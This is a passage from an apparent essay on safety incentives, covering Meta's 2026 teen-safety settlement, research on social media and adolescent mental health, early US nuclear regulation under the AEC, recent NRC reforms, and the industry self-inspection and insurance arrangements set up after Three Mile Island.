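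On 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states and several territories. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years and did not admit wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta's figure of $18 billion apparently includes a separate settlement with Texas. Florida did not join the settlement and continued its lawsuit.

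Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) sets out the design changes. Teenagers in the participating states get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift. The apps lock between midnight and 6 am, most notifications are silenced from 8 am to 3 pm, and a prompt appears after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Like counts are hidden by default, a change that Meta had allegedly estimated would cost it 1 per cent of advertising revenue. These defaults matter because so few teenagers had switched on the optional versions. But Swift and Dinzeo (2026) observed in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that they leave Meta's recommendation business largely intact. Teenagers still get a feed with personalised ranking unless they choose one without it.

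An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations, and the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The audits end after five years, halfway through the agreement. *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) adds that ending the trial early kept part of the evidence from the public.

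Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $550 million a day. The table compares that with the sums at stake for Meta in 2026, including those in another New Mexico case, this one about privacy.

| Case | Sum against Meta | Equivalent in 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | $4.2 million | 11 minutes |
| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | Less than two days |
| Settlement with 47 states | About $12 billion guaranteed, $17.1 billion at most | 22 to 31 days, spread over ten years |
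| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion | 45 days |

Even the full settlement averages $1.7 billion a year, about 0.9 per cent of one year's revenue. If hiding like counts from everyone still cost 1 per cent of revenue, it would cost Meta more each year than the payments. The settlement hides likes only from teenagers, so that term costs less, but the comparison explains why the design changes may trouble Meta more than the payments. Meta's shares were up about 1.5 per cent by midday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, which suggests investors had feared worse.

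### Terms that depend on rivals

About 30 per cent of the money is due only if Meta's rivals accept similar restrictions and make matching payments. The daily limit and the night-time block last five years if the rivals refuse. If they agree, both measures last ten years and Meta must tighten them. Meta argued that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", which puts it in the same position as the careful firm in the earlier two-firm example. The industry-wide condition can also fail if a new app attracts at least five million teenagers who spend half an hour a day on it for four months.

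Here the record does support the view that competition, and not only the wish for profit, holds safety back. A company with no rivals would gain nothing by making its restrictions depend on what rivals do. Competition isn't needed to explain the WhatsApp story, though, and a monopoly that sold advertising would also want its users' time. Meta may have been posturing, since a promise to pay $5 billion more costs nothing if the others refuse.

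So far YouTube and TikTok have given Meta little of what it wanted. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, refused to join the settlement in September, saying that YouTube already had safeguards and had invested heavily in them (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*). TikTok settled with Alabama alone. It agreed to pay the state $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle, according to the settlement text reviewed in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). Keller judges TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's and objects to both settlements, arguing that the companies use public enforcement for their own ends when they pay state officials to impose rules on competitors or to bring other states into a deal. Keller also objects that the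 First Amendment might forbid a legislature from enacting some of the same rules, and that users had no say in the negotiations.

### Whether social media makes teenagers ill

In Los Angeles, the companies mainly argued that nobody has proved that social media causes mental illness. Kaley's medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. Zuckerberg told the jury that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Jurors had to decide only whether the platforms were a "substantial factor" in harming one woman, so their verdict cannot settle what social media does to teenagers in general, which researchers disagree about.

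Much of the evidence comes from surveys. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed answers from 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. They ran thousands of defensible versions of the analysis and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06 in size. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge object that such averages mix television with social media and boys with girls. Haidt puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, which would account for no more than 4 per cent of the variation. Neither figure shows whether social media makes adolescents unhappy or whether unhappy adolescents use it more.

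Facebook's early history allows a better test, because the site opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations more where Facebook had arrived, which the paper estimates is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The staggered rollout makes this strong evidence that Facebook caused the decline, but the students were young adults, and Facebook did not yet have an endless ranked feed.

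Experiments have found effects of a similar size. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid some users to stay off one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election and compared them with users who stayed off for only a week. Across about 35,000 people, the longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. Christopher Ferguson's *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* (2024) combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt replies that this average includes breaks of a few days or less, when people may be in withdrawal. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health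 across the population.

A small average effect can matter when a product has many users. If 10 per cent of teenagers would have a disorder anyway, symptoms follow a bell curve, and social media worsens everyone's symptoms by 0.06 standard deviations, the share with a disorder rises to about 11.1 per cent. Among 20 million teenagers, that is about 220,000 more cases, yet a study of a few hundred people would not reliably detect the shift. This is only an illustration, because it uses an effect measured in adults and assumes that it is the same for everyone.

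Experiments on individuals also miss what a person loses by being the only one to leave. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students what payment they would need to give up an app for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if everyone else stayed. If the other students at their college left too, they would have paid an average of $28 to be rid of TikTok and $10 to be rid of Instagram. Students stated these values in an experiment rather than revealing them over years of use, but the result provides an answer to Zuckerberg's question, which is that people may keep using a product they would rather did not exist because their friends are on it.

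Even if the average effect on mental health is close to zero, the states' claim that Meta collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent is just as strong, because federal law requires consent whether or not the child comes to harm. The New Mexico privacy case did not depend on mental health either. It arose because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers cited a 2010 newspaper article in which Zuckerberg told users they controlled how their information was shared. The judge found in October 2026 that Facebook's promise of control was false and its deception intentional. Jurors had rejected the state's other claim, that Facebook lied about removing harmful content, and Meta expects to win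 on appeal. If the judgment stands, a company can owe billions of dollars over a public promise, at least when the promise misdescribes what the company is already doing. Koum's assurance about advertisements was about the future, and that kind of promise is harder to prove false when it is made.

Uncertainty about the harm is also a reason to investigate it early, while the product is still easy to change. Meta had been warned about body image by 2019. The states opened their investigation in 2021, sued in 2023 and won design changes in 2026. A girl who was 14 when the Journal published Instagram's slides was an adult by the time Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers by default.

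## The view that public rules decide what survives: nuclear power to 1975

Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use of its apps only after US states sued it, and US airlines competed on price under safety standards that the government never relaxed. Some people conclude that companies mostly do what the rules reward. On this view, competition need not erode safety, because a rule that binds every firm removes the advantage of skimping on safety. A protection lasts if someone outside the company has the power and a reason to enforce it, so it matters who writes and enforces the rules.

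The early history of nuclear power in the United States is the best evidence for this view. The industry had a safety regulator before it had a commercial plant, but Congress had also told that regulator to make the industry grow.

### One agency with two jobs

After the Second World War, the US government kept nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and excluded private business. In 1954 Congress passed a new Act that opened the field to companies. It directed the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. The AEC also kept its weapons programme. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these three duties proved incompatible within a single agency.

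Most of the hurry came from the government. Forecasts in the early 1950s suggested no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop it first. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, described a "nuclear power race" in 1953 and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. Officials also wanted to show, now that both sides had hydrogen bombs, that nuclear technology could be used for good.

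The utilities that would have to buy the reactors were hesitant. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidise some of their own research and waive its fuel charges for seven years if they paid to build and run the plants. By August, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans. But participants at a business symposium concluded in 1957 that nuclear power was unlikely to bring quick profits for another decade. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had said in 1954 that nuclear power could provide electricity "too cheap to meter". Walker and Wellock call this remark a flight of fancy, because the AEC and the industry both knew how expensive the plants would be.

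Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, thought progress was too slow. In 1956 two of them proposed a bill to have the government build six plants itself, and it narrowly failed. The AEC wanted private companies to build the plants, so it now had to prove that they would.

Strict safety rules could have held back nuclear power. Willard Libby, another commissioner, worried in 1955 that it would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Engineers also had too little experience of how steel and other metals would hold up inside a power reactor to write detailed standards. The AEC therefore judged each plant separately and in two steps. A company could start building once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk, but had to satisfy the AEC again before loading fuel. This let construction go ahead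 while safety questions were still open. By the time the AEC answered them, the company would already have spent millions on a plant that the agency wanted finished.

### The breeder reactor near Detroit

In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to make more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. It also doubted that the utilities could resolve the safety questions on their schedule and urged the AEC to run more experiments first.

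Congress learned of these doubts almost by accident. At a budget hearing in June, a congressman accused the utilities of not really intending to build. Strauss replied that they had already spent $8 million and that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Murray disclosed the safety committee's conclusions while arguing for more research money. The AEC then offered the Joint Committee a copy of the report only on condition that it stay confidential, and the Joint Committee refused. The AEC would not give the governor of Michigan a copy at all.

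On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit, with Murray against. The AEC's staff had recommended it because the utilities had agreed to run tests that would answer the safety committee's questions. The majority added the word "conditional" to make clear that the plant could not operate until they did. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that "we would not ordinarily issue a construction permit" before being satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay an important programme.

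Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966. According to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a fault in the circulation of the sodium coolant destroyed 2 of the 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, and they call the title of a later book about the accident, *We Almost Lost Detroit*, sensationalist.

The accident does not show whether the safety committee or the AEC was right in 1956. The committee had said that nobody knew enough to rule out danger, not that the reactor would fail, and the protective layers that the AEC relied on did hold. It is easier to fault how the AEC made its decision. Before the review was over, its chairman had promised to attend the groundbreaking, and the agency kept its own experts' doubts from the people living nearby.

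### The Price-Anderson bargain

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked his staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. They suggested instead that Congress establish the safety committee by law, publish its reports on licence applications and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three measures.

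Anderson got them passed by attaching them to a bill that the AEC and the industry badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other American industry, but a severe accident might cost much more. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would not load fuel at its Indian Point plant near New York until somebody solved the insurance problem. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that without government cover, his company would stop work on a plant it was building for a utility.

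The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 provided $500 million of public cover on top of the $60 million. Nobody had a reliable way to estimate the damage from an accident, and Anderson picked the figure rather arbitrarily because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check". The AEC reluctantly accepted his reforms to avoid endangering the insurance.

The companies' reluctance complicates Shavell's example of the utility that builds a nuclear plant only because it is judgment-proof. General Electric and Consolidated Edison had large existing businesses to lose, and fear of liability made General Electric threaten to stop building and Consolidated Edison threaten to leave its plant idle. The Act took most of that fear away. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $400 million of damage to its neighbours. The expected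 damage is

0.0001 × $400 million = $40,000 a year.

An owner that had to pay those claims itself would gain from any precaution that removed the danger for less than $40,000 a year. If insurers and taxpayers pay them instead, the precaution doesn't reduce the owner's liability costs unless it lowers the insurance premium. The owner could still lose the plant in an accident, which gives it a good reason to protect the reactor but not to build it farther from a city.

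The public therefore depended more on the AEC's licensing decisions after 1957, and Anderson's reforms at least let outsiders see how the agency reached those decisions. Congress later changed the insurance so that reactor owners shared the cost of one another's accidents.

### The reactor boom

By 1962 the United States had only 14 commercial reactors running or under construction, and none could compete with coal. The next year General Electric offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money on the contract but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse, its main rival, also began offering fixed prices, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped.

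The market they hoped for arrived quickly, as Walker and Wellock's figures show.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

Low prices were only part of the reason. Utilities had begun to connect their networks, so a company with a very large plant could sell its surplus power to others. Public concern about air pollution was also making coal more expensive to burn.

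Larger plants were expected to produce cheaper electricity, and the manufacturers moved from designs of 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, although nobody had run a reactor much above 200. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". They had done the same with coal plants since the early 1950s, and by the late 1960s the approach was going badly there too. One executive said that his company had hoped its huge new coal units would run like the old ones, but they didn't.

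The AEC's regulators could not keep up with their work. Between 1965 and 1970, their numbers grew by about 50 per cent while their licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, so each had between four and five times as much work. Walker and Wellock report that the wait for a construction permit grew from about a year to more than 18 months. Longstreth and colleagues give a steeper rise, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. One utility executive called the licensing process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". The delay came partly from the backlog and partly from the harder safety questions that bigger reactors raised.

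The view that competition erodes safety fits these years better than it fits the 1950s. General Electric and Westinghouse competed for customers, which helped to produce more and larger reactors than the regulators could properly examine. Stronger public rules might still have limited this effect. The AEC could have refused to license a 1,000-megawatt plant until a 500-megawatt one had run for a few years, but it was unlikely to do so because it had orders to promote the industry.

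### The cooling tests

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the material in its core is still radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more water before the fuel melts. Engineers had been confident that the containment building around a small reactor would hold even if the fuel melted. But larger cores gave off more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion.

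The safety committee warned that molten fuel could burn through a plant's concrete floor, which people nicknamed the "China syndrome". An AEC task force reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable but that the building might not contain one. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which engineers had hardly tested. Meanwhile, utilities wanted to build closer to cities, and the AEC had become willing to approve suburban sites.

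The AEC had been planning since the early 1960s to build a reactor in Idaho to study loss of coolant. The project was chronically late, partly because the AEC took money from it to develop breeder reactors, despite complaints from its own regulators.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. The model was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor. The researchers let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

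The model differed from a real reactor in its size, design and water channels, so the tests did not prove that the emergency systems in power plants would fail. But the results surprised the people who ran the tests, which cast doubt on the calculations engineers were using to predict how real systems would behave.

The AEC tried to deal with the problem quietly and withheld the results even from the Joint Committee. Utilities and Congress were pressing the AEC to issue licences faster, opponents were contesting several new plants, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme. In June 1971 the AEC published interim standards for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the question. Even so, the standards limited how hot a reactor could run and would force some plants to produce less power.

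News of the tests came out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group founded two years earlier, called the standards "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC agreed to public hearings, which took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings led to small but important changes in the final rule.

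The AEC kept quiet because bad news threatened a programme that it had a legal duty to advance. It had no shareholders, so the profit motive does not explain its silence, though it may seem to explain why Boeing's representatives later failed to tell the FAA about a catastrophic simulator test.

### Congress splits the agency

The AEC sometimes reasoned like a company. In the late 1960s, critics asked it to stop nuclear plants from discharging hot water into rivers and lakes, where it could harm fish. The AEC replied that it could legally regulate only radiation. It also opposed bills to give it authority over hot water discharges unless they applied to coal and oil plants too, because it feared that cooling equipment would put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. A regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power would have had much less reason to worry about the industry's market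 share.

Congress eventually passed a law that covered most fossil fuel plants as well. By then many utilities had changed their minds. Their owners were the same, but the utilities had found that lawsuits, delays and bad publicity cost them more than cooling towers did. By 1971 most of the nuclear plants planned for inland waterways included cooling systems.

In July 1971 a federal appeals court also forced the AEC to change, ruling that its narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's "political, social, and commercial battles".

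But a new chairman could not change the agency's legal duties. Critics compared the arrangement to letting a fox guard a henhouse. According to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters of nuclear power had also come to favour a separate regulator, although not always for safety reasons. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license plants faster.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the act divided the AEC into the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975, more than 18 years after the vote on the Detroit reactor led Anderson to raise the idea.

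The split gave final decisions on safety to people who had no duty to promote reactors, but it could not change the plants already built. In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The plant's owner was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation.

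The AEC's history supports the claim that rules and enforcers shape what companies do, but it gives little reason to trust an authority just because it is public. In 1956 the companies were cautious, while the AEC, under pressure from Congress and worried about the Soviet Union, overrode its own safety experts. Competition between countries affected the AEC much as competition between firms affects a manager with a launch date. This was not regulatory capture, at least in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense, because Congress, not the industry, had made promoting nuclear power part of the regulator's job.

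In the AEC's defence, no American reactor had caused a public disaster by 1975, and Walker and Wellock credit its regulatory staff with demanding high standards of design and construction over the industry's protests. But only 11 plants were running in mid-1971, and most of the large ones were still on order or under construction, so the clean record was little evidence of how safe the large ones would be.

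### The regulator under pressure again, 2025–26

Congress and the White House have recently directed the NRC to give some weight to the industry's growth, as the AEC did. In 2024 large majorities of both parties passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to revise its mission so that its work would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Donald Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Its opening paragraph names AI among the industries that need the power.

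Trump argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of having too little nuclear power, including pollution from other fuels. Companies had completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. He ordered the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, to cut staff outside priority areas such as reactor licensing, and to streamline public hearings. He also told it to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk.

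The figures on reactors are weaker evidence against the NRC than they seem. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island the next year made regulation stricter. Longstreth and colleagues attribute the failure of a second wave of projects after 2005 largely to cheap natural gas, weak demand for electricity and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

The NRC had more than 25 new rules under way by mid-2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a single 553-page proposal. In October the NRC finished a rule that lets companies rely on the Energy and War Departments' earlier approvals of demonstration reactors.

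Two of the changes affect the protections that Anderson won in 1957:

- **Hearings.** The NRC will try to finish most contested hearings in about a year, and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). They used to take years. Hearings will now start while the NRC's staff are still reviewing the plant, so opponents may have to argue their case before they have seen the staff's conclusions.
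- **The safety committee.** Under a rule announced in November, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported. The committee's own chairman supports the change. It takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections.

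There is a good case for much of this. Longstreth and colleagues, who wrote for a non-profit group that favours energy innovation, argue that the committee adds little when it reviews another copy of a familiar reactor. They also want Congress to abolish the hearing that the NRC must hold even when nobody objects to a plant. The NRC has already become faster without obvious harm. It finished its technical review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. A committee with a narrower remit would still have examined the Detroit breeder, which was as novel as any design of its time.

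The same group is more worried about the NRC's independence. The administration fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson and placed staff from its Department of Government Efficiency at the agency. The White House now reviews the NRC's rules before they are proposed, so the NRC can no longer show early drafts to the public, who have only 30 days to comment once a rule is proposed. Longstreth and colleagues also point out that many of today's applicants are start-ups, and a company facing bankruptcy has reason to take larger risks on a demonstration reactor. General Electric and Consolidated Edison had enough to lose in 1957 to fear liability, but a start-up close to failure would have little with which to pay damages.

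In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the changes weaken both safety standards and the regulator, and that the government is using a supposed AI arms race to justify them. AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. If these figures are right, faster licensing will bring AI companies little power by then, while the weaker rules could last for decades. Guerra and Khlaaf also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that will supply them.

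One of their fears has so far come only partly true. In July 2026 the NRC proposed keeping the assumption that any dose of radiation may do harm, but replacing the open-ended duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" with graded requirements for doses below the legal limit.

Trump's order could reduce the safety committee only to the minimum the law requires, because Congress had written the committee into law in 1957. No law protected the NRC's practice of sharing early drafts, so a presidential order was enough to end it. Only Congress can remove the committee's remaining duties, and members of Congress are already discussing a draft bill that would make those duties easier to narrow.

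## The view that owners can profit from safety: nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Rules matter less if an accident would ruin the company that causes it. A nuclear plant costs billions of dollars and earns money only while it runs, and a serious accident can end that income permanently. Some people therefore argue that the profit motive encourages safety, and that an owner who skimps on maintenance is making a business mistake.

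By the logic of Shavell's model, owners can profit from safety when they bear most of the cost of an accident, but not when other people do. The American nuclear industry has had accidents and near misses of both kinds. About half of its reactors later passed to owners with a stronger profit motive, which allowed economists to test the argument.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained away for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. The emergency cooling system came on as designed, but the operators thought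 the reactor had too much water and turned the flow down. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that the fundamental problems were "people-related" and that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Operators had poor training and confusing instructions, and both the industry and the NRC had come to assume the plants were safe enough.

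The commission also found that the industry had missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they noticed the open valve in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island.

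The accident hurt the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, far more than it hurt the neighbours. Insurers paid about $71 million for claims from the public and legal costs. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the clean-up alone at $1 billion. The company also had to arrange $412 million of credit to buy replacement electricity, and state regulators would not let it charge customers for the interest. Its undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until October 1985. According to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, the company received $300 million from its property insurance, so it bore most of the loss itself.

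The accident cost the owner more than ten times what it cost the public, but that ratio depended on the containment building. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union did enormous damage off the site, as Dubin and Rothwell pointed out a year later, and no owner could have paid for it.

The accident also threatened companies that had done nothing wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped licensing new plants for about a year, and operators realised that an accident at any one plant could close them all. The industry explains its response in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*: "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility".

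### Inspection by rivals

The Kemeny commission had told the industry to write its own standards and check that plants met them. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it.

INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. They watch people work, compare the plant with the industry's standards and give it a score from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn one another's scores, but the public does not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, describes what happens between inspections:

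- **Reporting.** Plants tell INPO about equipment failures and other events, the most urgent within six working days. INPO looks for patterns and warns the other members, which is what Babcock & Wilcox failed to do in 1978.
- **Compulsory recommendations.** Members must act on INPO's two most serious grades of warning, and inspectors later check that they have.
- **Closer supervision.** INPO can move a weak plant from ordinary monitoring to "augmented" or "full" monitoring and require it to carry out a recovery plan.
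- **Pressure from the top.** If a company still does not comply, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive, and then to its board.

INPO used the last of these powers against Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chief executive and president soon left. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had done considerably less to any of its members when King and Lenox studied it. But INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years with little result, and management changed only after the government had shut the plant.

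Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the White House commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, told reporters that the commission might recommend a similar body for oil companies. Claims Journal (2010) reported that he wanted this body in addition to strong federal regulation.

### Insurance that makes each owner pay for the others

Insurance reinforces the inspections by giving each owner a financial stake in the safety of the other plants. The NRC requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor, and only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells it. NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* explains that such a company keeps its profits or returns them to policyholders as dividends or lower premiums. A large claim from one plant therefore costs the owners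 of all the others money.

INPO scores each plant, and NEIL, which expects its policyholders to belong to INPO, takes the score into account when setting premiums. An owner who lets a plant's standards slip therefore pays more before anything has gone wrong. An ordinary insurer would have to hire its own experts to judge a reactor, but NEIL's owners already pay INPO to do it.

Dubin and Rothwell report that in the 1980s American Nuclear Insurers, a separate insurance pool that covers harm to the public, could cut a plant's premium by up to 20 per cent or raise it by up to 30 per cent, depending on its safety record. The average premium was about $800,000, so the best and worst plants might differ by $400,000 a year. Dubin and Rothwell expected an accident to cost the plant's owner about $100 million a year in replacement power that customers would not pay for. The premium probably matters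 more as a warning that a finance director will notice than as a penalty.

The 1957 insurance bargain left taxpayers to cover liability to the public after a bad accident. Owners now cover most of that share through retrospective premiums, which they pay only after an accident at any plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current sums.

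| Harm to the public | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers of the damaged site | $500 million |
| The next $15.0 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | $158 million per reactor |
| A further surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners | $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | None fixed |

If an accident did $10 billion of damage to the public, insurers would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company whose only reactor caused the accident would pay $100 million, about 1 per cent of the damage, and companies that had no part in it would pay the remaining $9.4 billion of the owners' share.

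The arrangement gives every owner a strong reason to worry about the other plants, and hence to support INPO, but a weaker reason to worry about the harm its own plant could do. The economist Anthony Heyes judged that the law had largely removed liability for off-site damage from individual operators. As a remedy, Dubin and Rothwell proposed a discount on the premium for owners who made their plants safer. They modelled how long an owner would wait to install a safety system that reduced the risk of an accident by a tenth. With an equal retrospective premium of $5 million per reactor, the limit at the time, the owner did best to install the system 3.81 years after the NRC required it. Raising the premium to $65 million shortened the wait to only 3.58 years, but adding a 30 per cent discount for installing the system cut it to 1.65 years. The figures depend on assumed costs and accident rates,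 but the reason for the difference is general. An owner can do little to avoid paying for accidents at other plants, but it can earn a discount by making its own plant safer. Congress later raised the premium more than thirtyfold but kept it equal for all reactors.

Nobody has yet had to pay a retrospective premium, because the claims from Three Mile Island fell within the first layer of insurance, then $140 million. The system may be too small for a worse accident. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Owners would also pay slowly. The law caps each reactor's contribution at $24.7 million a year, so the full premium would take almost seven years to collect.

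Reactors below 100 megawatts, which many start-ups want to build, are outside the shared layer of insurance, in which owners of large reactors would pay for one another's accidents. Owners of these smaller reactors must buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of cover, and the federal government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. Owners of large reactors therefore have less money at stake in how a start-up runs a small one.

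### When half the reactors changed hands

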